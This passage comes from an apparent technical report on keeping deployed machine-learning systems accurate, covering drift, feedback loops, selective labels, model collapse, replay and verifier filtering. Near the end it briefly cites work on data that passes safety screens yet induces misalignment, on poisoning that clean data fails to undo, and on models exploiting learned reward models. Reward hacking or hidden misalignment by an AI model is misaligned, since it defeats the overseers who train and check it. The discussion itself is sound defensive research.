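Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, give a general form of this trade-off. If each period supplies one observation and the true value $\mu_t$ moves by at most $\Delta$ per period, the average over the last $k$ periods, $\hat\mu_{t,k}$, has an error of roughly

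$$|\hat\mu_{t,k}-\mu_t| \lesssim (k-1)\Delta + \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

The first term grows as the window gets longer, while the second shrinks. The best window is proportional to $\Delta^{-2/3}$, so if the world changes eight times more slowly, the window should be about four times longer.

Nobody knows $\Delta$ in advance, so Han and colleagues choose the window from the data. Their method compares the average over each window with the average over every shorter window. If the difference is larger than sampling error can explain, the older data are probably out of date. The method then picks the window with the smallest estimated total error, and is nearly as accurate as the best window in hindsight.

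In *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026), a fault-detection model adapted to a sudden change more slowly with a window of 2,000 examples than with a window of 100, but eventually became more accurate. More frequent retraining doesn't always help. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* covered six years and measured how often a model ranked a patient who needed admission above one who did not. The model did so 87.5% of the time without retraining, 89.3% with retraining every six months and 89.2% with retraining every three.

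### When a prediction changes the outcome

A hypothetical hospital alarm flags 100 patients with certain warning signs, 60 of whom would deteriorate under ordinary care. Nurses respond to the alarm with early treatment, which prevents 30 of those cases. The records then show only 30 deteriorations, so the alarm's measured precision falls from 60% to 30%, even though it flags the same patients as before.

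If the hospital retrains on these records, the model learns that the signs carry half their real risk. If a more effective treatment prevented nearly every case, the model would learn that the signs are harmless. A later version might then stop flagging patients with these signs, and they would start deteriorating again.

*Predicting acute kidney injury at hospital re-entry* describes the same problem. When a doctor sees that a patient is at high risk and prevents the injury by giving extra fluids, the training data pair a high-risk history with a good outcome. The researchers assumed this effect was negligible but acknowledged that neither internal nor external validation could detect it. Test records from another hospital can contain the same misleading labels.

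The bias can also go in the opposite direction. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts that transplant patients with severe lung failure have a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital offers ECMO only to patients whose predicted chance is above 10%. So the transplant patients don't receive it, and die. After retraining, the model predicts that such patients have no chance of survival.

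The ECMO model would look accurate even while contributing to deaths, and the alarm would prevent harm but look inaccurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* concludes from a formal analysis that a model can keep its measured accuracy after release and still cause harm. A programme therefore cannot judge such a system solely by comparing its predictions with recorded outcomes.

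Public services already face this problem. Scotland's health service uses a score called SPARRA to predict emergency hospital admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* acknowledges that when researchers built the fourth version, family doctors could already see the third version's scores and might have acted on them.

### Whether repeated retraining settles

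Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. They describe a model by its parameters $\theta$ and use four main terms:

- The distribution map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ gives the data that result from putting model $\theta$ into use.
- Performative risk is a model's average loss, or error score, on the data that result from its own use.
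- A performatively stable model is already the best fit to those data, so retraining on them returns the same model.
- A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all the available models.

Repeated retraining fits each new model to the data produced under the previous one:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(Z;\theta),$$

where $Z$ is a case with its outcome and $\ell$ is the loss.

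Whether this process settles depends on three numbers. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit. The strong convexity $\gamma$ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss as the parameters change, so a larger $\gamma$ means the loss rises more steeply away from the best model. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or parameters change.

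Suppose two versions of a model differ by a distance $d$. The data they produce differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, which changes the slope of the loss by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. Because the loss curves upwards by at least $\gamma$, the best-fitting models for the two datasets differ by at most $\varepsilon\beta d/\gamma$. If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, that distance is smaller than $d$. Each round of retraining therefore brings the model closer to a single stable point $\theta_{\text{PS}}$:

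$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta_{\text{PS}}\| \le \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta_t-\theta_{\text{PS}}\|.$$

In the hospital example, suppose nurses treat a share of the patients with warning signs equal to the predicted risk $p$. The actual risk is 60% if they treat nobody and 30% if they treat everyone, or $0.6 - 0.3p$ in general. If the first prediction is 60%, retraining changes it to 42%, then 47.4%, then 45.8%, and it settles at about 46.2%. With squared error as the loss, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the condition is $\varepsilon < 1$. Here $\varepsilon = 0.3$, and each round reduces the distance to the final value to 30% of what it was.

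Now suppose nurses treat everyone when the predicted risk is above 50% and nobody when it is below. A prediction of 60% leads to treatment, so the next model learns 30%. Nurses then treat nobody, and the model after that learns 60% again. Retraining alternates between 60% and 30% indefinitely, because a tiny change in prediction around the cutoff causes a large change in outcome. Cutoffs are common. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) mentions schools that intervene when a student's predicted chance of graduating falls below a set level.

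The theorem also requires strong convexity, which neural networks generally lack. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can alternate forever without it, even when the model's influence is very small. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) relaxes this requirement, but only by assuming a stricter limit on how the data respond to the model.

Even a stable model may be a poor guide. The 46.2% figure correctly predicts what will happen if nurses keep acting on it, but it understates the risk to a patient they don't treat. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable points to echo chambers because the data a stable model produces never contradict it.

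More recent work shows that retraining can settle even when a model's influence is strong. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video and promotes those with high predictions. Let $f^*$ be the video's underlying quality, $f_t$ the current prediction, and $a$ and $b$ the influence of each on actual watch time. With a penalty $\delta$ on large predictions, retraining gives

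$$f_{t+1} = \frac{a f^* + b f_t}{1+\delta}.$$

If $b = 2$ and there is no penalty, predictions generally grow without limit. With a penalty of $\delta = 4$, each round shrinks the gap between the predictions and a fixed point proportional to $f^*$ to 40% of its previous size. The penalty changes the scale of the predictions. It preserves the ranking of videos if $b$ is the same for all of them, but the ranking can be wrong if $b$ varies. These errors may be acceptable for recommendations, but a doctor needs the actual probability.

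### Comparison groups that receive no score

To learn patients' risk under ordinary care, a hospital needs data from patients whose care the model did not influence. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes leaving a random group of patients unscored and training the next version of the model on them. Patients who were scored but not treated are not an adequate substitute, because doctors may have had reasons for leaving them untreated that the records don't show.

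The harm can be severe. In the hospital example, withholding the alarm leads to 30 avoidable deteriorations for every 100 patients with the warning signs. Estimating these patients' 60% risk without the alarm, with a standard error of five percentage points, requires withholding it from about 96 of them, which leads to about 29 avoidable deteriorations.

The case for a comparison group is stronger when the score brings a smaller benefit to each person. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues examine a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. In their example, a health service covers 400,000 pregnancies over five years and then refits the score. Using synthetic data that resembles the original records, they estimate that the service should leave 10,271 pregnancies (2.6%) unscored. Under their assumptions, the best group size grows with the square root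 of the population, so a service with four times as many pregnancies needs a group only twice as large. A single hospital would have to leave a much larger share of its patients unscored.

They argue that a comparison group can be the ethical choice because it limits the harm from missing or inaccurate scores to a few people, while the alternatives make the score less accurate for everyone. This argument is reasonable for a score with a modest benefit, but much harder to accept for an alarm that prevents deaths.

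Balcarcel and colleagues discuss other approaches. One is a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns whole hospitals or units to work with or without the model. Such a trial can take years, and the model may be out of date by the time it ends. Another is to estimate each patient's risk separately with and without treatment. This doesn't require withholding the model from anyone, but it needs detailed treatment records. Without trial data, it also assumes that no unrecorded factor affected both the treatment and the outcome.

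### Outcomes that appear only where the model directs attention

Sometimes an outcome never appears. A lender doesn't find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan, and a court doesn't find out whether a defendant it detained would have committed another offence. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because an earlier decision determines which cases get a label.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) model predictive policing with an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day, a police officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching neighbourhood. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The proportion of each colour represents the system's estimate of where crime happens.

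If the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the proportion settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls and early luck, when it should settle at half. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the neighbourhood with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols, although it has only 52% of the crime.

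Crime reports from residents can reduce the error, because they don't depend on where the police go. Under Ensign and colleagues' formula, the neighbourhood with a 10% crime rate gets 29% of patrols if these reports make up 5% of the weight in the data, and 46% if they make up half. Its correct share is 48%. This assumes that residents report crime equally well everywhere, which the researchers acknowledge is often untrue.

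Their remedy is to discard records in proportion to how often police visit. Suppose police find a crime on 10% of the days they spend in either of two neighbourhoods, and they spend 90 days in one and ten in the other. They discover about nine crimes in the first and one in the second. Discarding 90% of the first group and 10% of the second leaves an expected 0.9 from each, which matches the equal crime rates. In simulations based on estimated drug use in Oakland, this brought patrols close to the correct split, while the uncorrected urn sent them all to one area.

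However, the method discards 82% of the records in this example. Reweighting keeps them all and divides each count by the neighbourhood's share of visits, giving $9/0.9 = 10$ and $1/0.1 = 10$. But the second estimate is very noisy because it rests on a single crime. And if police never visit a neighbourhood, there are no records to reweight.

Selective labels can mislead a model even if its predictions have no effect on people's behaviour. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example, adapted here to lending, in which every applicant would repay but the model accepts only a group that makes up 10% of them. Everyone it accepts repays, so each round of retraining appears to confirm its rule, because the training data contain no outcomes for the other 90%, who would also have repaid.

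Their solution uses upper and lower limits on the probability that a rejected applicant would repay, and trains the model to do well in the worst case within those limits. In a lending experiment, it worked almost as well as having every label. But somebody has to know reasonable limits in advance, and the guarantee becomes weak if the limits are wide or the model rejects many people.

A more direct method is a random audit, in which the lender approves a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise reject, or the benefits office checks a random share of the claims its model would let through. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) points out that the audit rate must not depend on the model's scores, or the model will again influence which of its mistakes are found.

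Audits cost money and find few errors when errors are rare. Suppose a benefits model passes 9,500 claims a month and the office audits 1% of them, or 95. If 2% of those claims contain an error, the audit finds about two a month, and in 15% of months it finds none. *Hidden Tails* (2026) suggests spending a limited budget on revealing the outcomes that reduce uncertainty most for their cost. An office could keep a small random audit everywhere and choose any additional checks this way.

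### AI-written text in supposedly human data

AI output can also get back into a programme's training data when people mistake it for human writing. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) screens text collections for this before training. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, how many rare phrases appear, and how much three small language models differ in their estimates of how predictable the text is. These estimates differ less for AI-written text. It then combines the measures into one score for how far a collection differs from text written before generative AI became widespread.

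Detectors of AI-written text can mistake repetitive human writing, such as legal documents and computer code, for AI output. A simple threshold produced four times as many of these false alarms as intended. Myakala and colleagues brought the rate close to its target by using statistical corrections and choosing the threshold on a separate set of human documents. Their tests were small, and training a model on AI-written text did not measurably reduce its accuracy, so they could not show that removing such text helps. Removing too much also discards good human text. Keeping only text from before generative AI would be safer, but that text would contain nothing about later events or rules.

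AI output can also enter through the labels. If senior caseworkers see the assistant's suggested decision before giving their own, some will probably accept it without much thought, and the reference answers will start to repeat the assistant's mistakes. The office can prevent this by hiding the suggestion until the caseworker has answered, although each review then takes longer.

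## Training on verified data: mixing and filtering

Reference data can enter training through replay or filtering. Replay mixes earlier or trusted examples into each new round of training to counteract drift caused by new data. Filtering uses a verifier (a person, a program or another model) to reject bad new examples before the model learns from them.

### One update with replay

Suppose the benefits office updates its assistant once a month. It collects 8,000 claims from that month's logs and draws 2,000 at random from a store of claims that senior caseworkers have decided. The training software shuffles them together and splits them into small batches, each with about one verified claim in five. After each batch, it measures the model's errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. If claims of a certain type tend to be closed in the logs but referred by the caseworkers, the two sets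 of examples push the weights in opposite directions. The office then tests the updated model on verified claims that were not used in training, since a model usually does better on cases it has trained on.

A toy model gives a feel for what the verified share does over many rounds. Let $e_t$ be the model's error after round $t$, and let each round of new data add an error $b$. A verified share $a$ of the training data then removes the same share of the total error:

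$$e_{t+1} = (1-a)(e_t + b).$$

The error settles where the pull of the verified data cancels the push of the new data. Setting $e_{t+1} = e_t = e$ gives

$$e = \frac{b(1-a)}{a}.$$

The error settles at $19b$ with a verified share of 5% and at $4b$ with 20%. With no verified data, it grows by $b$ every round without limit. A small share also takes longer to make a difference. After ten rounds, the error is $10b$ without verified data, $7.6b$ with 5% and $3.6b$ with 20%, so a short trial could make 5% look less useful than it is. After 100 rounds, the error is $100b$, $18.9b$ and $4b$, respectively.

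Real networks are more complicated than the toy model, and a verified housing claim may do nothing to correct an error about disability claims. Still, the model suggests that replay limits the effect of a steady push but doesn't eliminate it. The final error in the model is also proportional to $b$, so a filter that halves the error in the new data halves the final error.

### How well replay preserves old abilities

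Most experiments on replay use small models, and they generally find that it helps. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a language model learned 3,000 facts in six successive tasks. By the end, it had kept 19.3% of its original recall of the first task. When half of each task's training material was replayed from earlier tasks, it kept 84.8%. Replay also raised average recall across all the facts from 12.6% to 31.0%, about half the 61.2% reached by training on everything at once. However, replay left less of each task's training for new facts, which hurt the second task most.

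Training on all the data at once is often impossible. There can be too much of it, as in the Bosch factories that Feuerriegel studied. The obstacle can also be legal. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) notes that some privacy-sensitive platforms may not keep any past data, which rules out ordinary replay. When past examples could be kept, replay nearly eliminated forgetting in a 2-billion-parameter model that turns written instructions into goals for managing computing resources. Performance stayed within 0.05 of the joint-training score, although the experiment covered only one model and two task orders.

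*ESCROW* (2026) comes closer to a deployed system. It maintains agents in company workflows by rewriting a bank of stored material after each batch of feedback. The experiment used four successive 15-day windows of production feedback, with 210 cases in each. Without a memory of past cases, the success rate on old cases fell from 0.857 to 0.7 over the four rounds, because later revisions brought back failures that earlier ones had fixed. With that memory, the rate stayed near 0.84, and the system learned from new cases about as well as it did without the memory. Replaying past cases is therefore useful even when the learning happens outside the model's weights.

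None of this establishes how large the replay share should be. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026) tried five shares while training a very small Spanish-language model for cybersecurity, and tested whether it could still hold a conversation. The scores were 0.9 with no replay or 5%, 0.8 with 10%, and 1.0 with 25% or 50%. The developers chose 25%, which was reasonable for their model. But the dip at 10% suggests that chance affected the scores, and one training pass per setting can't support a general rule.

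Instead of fixing the share in advance, *Replay on Demand* (2026) adjusts it during training. For each replay example $x$, it compares the current model's loss with that of the original model:

$$\rho(x;\theta_t) = \ell_{\theta_t}(x) - \ell_{\theta_0}(x).$$

If the loss on an old example was 1.2 before the update and is now 1.5, the increase of 0.3 is a sign of forgetting. Such signs determine how much replay the training uses, so it replays old data only where needed. But the method detects forgetting only on examples in the replay data. If the store contains no claims from people with two part-time jobs, the assistant can forget how to handle such claims without triggering more replay.

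A company that adapts another developer's model may not have the original training data. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes adapting Nemotron 3 Super, which came with public post-training data, and replaying some of those data together with text that the unmodified model had generated. In simple cases, generated text can be enough on its own. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a tiny model learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and a second kind of addition one after another, and replaying its own earlier outputs eliminated forgetting.

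Self-generated replay anchors the model to its earlier behaviour but does not provide reference data. Like a penalty for departing from an earlier version, it also retains the model's mistakes. If the assistant already mishandled conflicting documents at release, replaying its own answers would preserve that fault.

### When the error stays bounded

Forgetting is the loss of old abilities. When the new data include the model's own output, training on them also risks model collapse. Whether errors grow without limit from one training round to the next depends heavily on what happens to the old data.

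Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing old data with keeping it. They worked out the answer for linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. The first model learns from $T$ real examples with $d$ inputs and noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Each later round generates $T$ new labels from the latest model and adds fresh noise. If the new examples replace the old ones, the expected squared error after $n$ rounds is

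$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n.$$

If the examples accumulate, it is

$$E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

The sum stays small because the batch from round $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the data at that point. Its noise moves the estimate $1/i$ as much as it would if that batch were the only data, and adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error.

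Accumulation also makes the dataset larger, which could explain the benefit by itself. So Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a dataset that grows at the same rate but contains only the latest model's output. The table gives the error in each case as a multiple of the first model's error.

| Rounds | Replace | Growing, but all synthetic | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
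| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Error grows more slowly with a larger dataset, but it stops growing only if the original data and earlier batches stay in the training set. Even then, the final model is worse than the first, and keeping the old data adds no new information about the world.

Experiments with neural networks have mostly given the same result. Small language models trained on children's stories got worse when each round's output replaced the previous round's stories, and stayed as good or improved when the stories accumulated. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so this was not quite a test of human data.) A model that generates the shapes of molecules followed a similar pattern over eight rounds. With images of faces, however, the error still rose slowly as data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an earlier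 image experiment on a much smaller dataset, in which quality fell quickly even though the data accumulated.

The formula has another limit that matters more for deployed systems. It assumes that each round's noise averages to zero, whereas user ratings may push a model in the same direction every time. Suppose every synthetic batch adds the same error $b$. By the same reasoning, the total under accumulation is

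$$b\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{n}\right),$$

which is $1.9b$ after ten rounds, $4.2b$ after 100, and has no upper limit. Accumulation does better than a fixed 20% verified share for about the first 80 rounds, and then does worse, because the original data have shrunk to about 1% of the total. A programme that faces a steady push has to keep adding verified examples.

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, worked out how much real data is enough. In their set-up, each round trains on the same $n$ real examples plus $\lambda n$ examples from the latest model. They proved that retraining returns to the best available model if it starts close enough to that model and

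$$\lambda\left(1+\frac{L\varepsilon}{\alpha}\right) < \frac{1}{2}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the real data and the output of the best model of that type, $\alpha$ measures how sharply the fit worsens away from that model, and $L$ limits how much this sharpness changes when the data change. If the model type can match the data perfectly, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the condition is $\lambda < 1/2$, so more than two-thirds of the training data must be real. If the model type fits the data less well, the share of real data must be larger.

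The proof assumes unlimited samples. With a finite dataset, the model ends up near the best one, and the distance depends on the sampling error. The condition is sufficient but has not been shown to be necessary. In one experiment with small photographs, retraining stayed stable even with equal amounts of real and synthetic data, while for faces it was stable only when $\lambda$ was below about 0.5. Every model trained only on its own output got steadily worse.

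In this theory, training can reuse the same real examples every round. This helps a programme with a small store of expensive labels, provided the conditions it models do not change.

Systems also learn from one another's output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the models supplying the data are stable, but that collapse spreads from unstable ones. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, extend Bertrand and colleagues' threshold to networks of models. They find that the safe amount of synthetic data falls as the models become more sensitive to one another and as the network amplifies errors more. A provider could therefore manage its own data well and still have its model degraded by output from another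 provider's unstable model.

### Why other studies find that mixing fails

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They find that collapse can occur even if only 1% of the training data is synthetic. They too study linear regression, but they ask what happens in a single round as the dataset grows. With $n$ training examples, of which a share $p$ is synthetic, the error is approximately

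$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2c^2.$$

The value $c^2$ measures how far the rule behind the synthetic labels is from the true one. Adding data shrinks the first term but not the second. The table gives results for 100 inputs, with $\sigma^2$ and $c^2$ both equal to 1.

| Training examples | All real | 1% synthetic | 10% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0101 | 0.0200 |
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
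| 100 million | 0.000001 | 0.000101 | 0.010001 |

With 10,000 examples, the 1% of synthetic data makes almost no difference. With 100 million, it makes the error about 100 times larger, though still tiny. Dohmatob and colleagues call this collapse because extra data have stopped helping. Their result and that of Gerstgrasser and colleagues can both be true of the same system, because the latter use the word for errors that grow without bound from round to round, which doesn't happen in this table.

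Schaeffer and colleagues describe two teams that disagreed about the same graph, which showed an image generator's error doubling by the fifth round and then levelling off. The team that ran the experiment counted any increase as collapse. Gerstgrasser's team took the levelling off as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse.

The dispute is partly about definitions, but also about whether synthetic data add anything to the real data already in the mix. Dohmatob and colleagues calculate that as the dataset grows, the best weight to give flawed synthetic examples approaches zero. They also tested repeated rounds of mixing, with half of the data real. The error fell at the normal rate as the dataset grew, but the model did worse than one trained on the real half alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a similar finding for accumulation.

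This is a strong argument against padding a good dataset with a model's own output. It applies less directly to a deployed system, which trains on its logs because they contain things the verified store lacks, such as this month's claims. But operators should still be concerned, because "synthetic" here covers any data whose labels follow a different rule from the true one, including ratings from users who like flattery. If an office keeps adding such ratings, additional ones will eventually stop improving the assistant.

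The quality of the synthetic data also matters, as the formula implies. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested mixtures of natural and synthetic text in a single round of language-model training. Natural text rephrased by a model often helped, while textbook-style text that a model wrote from scratch often hurt, even when mixed with a large proportion of natural text. Rephrased text may do better because it is based on something a person wrote.

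### Generate, verify, retrain

Filtering is meant to reduce the error in the new data. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a common version, in which a model fitted to a small real dataset generates new examples and a verifier accepts or rejects each one. The next model trains only on the accepted examples, and the cycle repeats.

Their theory again uses linear regression. The true weights are $\theta^\star$, and the verifier has its own estimate of them, $\theta_c$. It accepts an example with inputs $x$ and answer $y$ if

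$$|y - x^\top\theta_c| \le r\|x\| + \sigma_c.$$

The verifier accepts an example only if its answer is close enough to what the verifier would have predicted. The allowance $\sigma_c$ covers ordinary noise, and a smaller radius $r$ leads to more rejections. The verifier's bias is the distance between its estimate $\theta_c$ and the truth $\theta^\star$, $\Delta = \|\theta^\star - \theta_c\|$. The model receives only the accepted examples, not $\theta_c$ itself.

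A hypothetical example shows how those yes-or-no answers carry information. Patients take 60 days on average to recover from an operation, with a standard deviation of ten days. A model trained on a few records puts the average at 55. The verifier puts it at 63 and accepts any generated record between 53 and 73 days. Many of the model's records fall below 53 and very few above 73, so the accepted records have a higher average than the full set, and the next model learns that higher average. The results below assume that each round generates a very large number of records and refits only the average.

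| Round | Model's average | Distance from the true 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 55.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 60.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 62.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 62.8 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 62.9 | 2.9 |

The first round removes most of the error. The model then overshoots the true value and moves towards 63, where it stops because the verifier rejects equal numbers of records at each end. The final model is more accurate than the initial model but less accurate than the model after one round. If the model had started at 59, the final model would have been less accurate than the initial one.

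Yi and colleagues explain the early gain as a trade-off between random error and bias. A model fitted to little data has a large random error. Rejecting implausible examples reduces that error but introduces the verifier's bias. One round helps if the reduction in random error outweighs the added bias and enough examples are accepted to keep new sampling noise low.

Over many rounds the bias wins. Their main theorem sets a limit on $S_k$, the expected squared distance between the model after $k$ rounds and the verifier's estimate:

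$$S_k \le \rho^{2k} S_0 + p\sigma^2\left(\frac{\rho}{n_{k-1}} + \frac{\rho^3}{n_{k-2}} + \dots + \frac{\rho^{2k-1}}{n_0}\right).$$

Here $p$ is the number of inputs, $n_j$ is the number of accepted examples for each input direction in a round, and $\rho$ is a constant below 1. The first term is the remaining influence of the starting model, which shrinks every round. The second is sampling noise, which disappears if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. The true weights $\theta^\star$ do not appear in the bound. The procedure uses the real data only to train the first model, and later rounds move the model to the verifier's own estimate, faster if the verifier is more selective.

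Without a verifier, nothing moves the model consistently in any direction. Larger samples can keep the random errors small, but the model has no way to improve. The case for filtering is that an accurate verifier adds new information, which accumulating data can't do.

The regression experiments matched the theory's predictions. With 100 real examples and 800 synthetic ones, one round helped when the verifier's bias was small and did harm when it was large. Over 60 rounds, a biased verifier led the model to the wrong answer, while an unbiased one kept improving it.

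For a more realistic test, Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, a separate network, the verifier, scored the generated images for realism, and only the best 10% of each digit were kept. They measured quality by Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when generated images are statistically closer to real ones. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the distance fell to 21.17, not far from the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000. Without filtering, the images deteriorated badly. With weaker verifiers, trained on fewer real images, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

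The near match with direct training is less surprising than it sounds, because the strong verifier had already learned from the images that the generator lacked. Anyone with 60,000 images could train on them directly, so the method makes more sense where checking is much easier than producing, as when a caseworker can recognise a sound decision letter in a minute but needs half an hour to write one.

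The last experiment used a small language model that summarises news articles. In each round, filtering kept the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. The model's score improved for several rounds and then levelled off with filtering, while it stayed near its starting level without filtering. The gains did not reverse, but this verifier could check summaries against the human-written ones, so the test provides little evidence about the imperfect verifiers that most programmes would have to use.

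### Choosing a verifier

If the model converges on the outputs its verifier accepts, the verifier's errors matter more than its strictness. Programs that run code or recompute an answer have almost no bias on the things they check. A payment calculator, for example, gives the same result however persuasive the accompanying letter is. But these programs accept anything they don't check, which is why the compile check in Song and colleagues' experiments didn't stop the models from getting worse. Checks against recorded outcomes, such as whether a claimant won an appeal, cover more of what matters, but they take longer, and the system's own decisions may have influenced the outcome.

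A person or a model can judge almost anything, including whether a letter is clear or a diagnosis makes sense, but a model judge may make the same mistakes as the generator. *DiagLoop* (2026) examines this problem in the diagnosis of machine faults and illnesses. Language models that invent training cases sometimes contradict the physics or the medicine, or leave two causes equally well supported, and a model judge prone to the same errors lets these cases through. *DiagLoop* argues for checking cases against the underlying physical or medical mechanism. For example, a simple physical rule could reject a case that describes a leaking pipe with rising pressure downstream, which a model judge might accept.

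Self-review is the extreme case. In Yi and colleagues' terms, the verifier's estimate changes whenever the model changes, so it no longer anchors the model. This fits the rubber-stamp effect that Song and colleagues found.

Some methods filter data with less outside judgement. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) noticed in *FORTIFAI* that language models assign unusually high probability to their own text. Their training method skips any token the model already predicts with probability above a set threshold, such as 90%. They report that models tolerated 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing, in tests where the share of real data fell from 100% to about 15% over six stages. The method needs little computation and no labels. But high confidence doesn't show whether a statement is true, so the method can slow a loss of variety without correcting a wrong rule.

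Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, instead train the filter on examples labelled good or bad. They reward it for choosing data that bring the next estimate closer to the estimate from the good examples. Their result so far covers only simple statistical distributions, and the filter can be no better than its labels.

Before relying on a verifier, a programme can test it on reference cases with known answers, including some deliberate errors. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 generated claims are right, and the verifier accepts 95% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. It passes 820 claims, of which 60 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 20% to about 7%. That is a good result if the 60 errors are random, but if they are all claims on which the source documents conflict, they push the assistant in the same direction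 every month.

The programme should also measure acceptance separately for rare cases. Suppose 10% of claims are unusual, and the verifier accepts 95% of correct ordinary claims but only 50% of correct unusual ones, because they look odd. If the model reproduces the mix of claims it was trained on, unusual claims fall to 5.5% of its output after one round and about 0.4% after five. The assistant could lose its ability to help the people who most need care, even if every accepted example were correct. Yi and colleagues avoided a similar problem by keeping a fixed share of each digit, since the easiest digits would otherwise have dominated. An office could set similar quotas for types of claim, or use replay to restore the missing types.

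Checking examples one at a time also has limits that a better verifier may not remove. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that adding clean data does not reliably undo the effects of poisoned data. The effect of an example depends on what else is in the training set, so a programme has to test the trained model as well as the data.

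## Keeping an updated model close to a trusted version

Verified examples are expensive, and they may correct a model only on the kinds of cases they include. Comparing the model with a trusted earlier version is much cheaper, because the earlier version can answer any case without new labels. The benefits office could run both versions on thousands of unlabelled claims and penalise the updated one wherever its answers differ. This can protect behaviour that nobody thought to test.

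Like self-generated replay, the anchor preserves the old version's mistakes, so the office still needs verified data to correct them.

### Measuring the distance between two models

The usual measure of distance is KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible answer $y$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

Suppose the incumbent refers a certain claim to a caseworker with probability 0.9 and closes it with probability 0.1, while the candidate's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence from incumbent to candidate is

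$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.365 - 0.139 = 0.226.$$

The result is zero only if the two models give identical probabilities. Swapping the models gives 0.311, so their order matters. Forward KL, which puts the incumbent first, becomes very large if the candidate almost never gives an answer that the incumbent often gives. Reverse KL, which puts the candidate first, becomes very large if the candidate often gives an answer that the incumbent almost never gives.

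In this example, both models still prefer referral. If the software always takes the most likely answer, the decision hasn't changed, but the KL divergence already shows that the candidate's probabilities have shifted.

### A penalty on the reward

Reinforcement learning often includes a KL penalty. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the reward usually comes from a learned model of human preferences, and a system that maximises it without restraint may exploit that model's errors. Training therefore maximises

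$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

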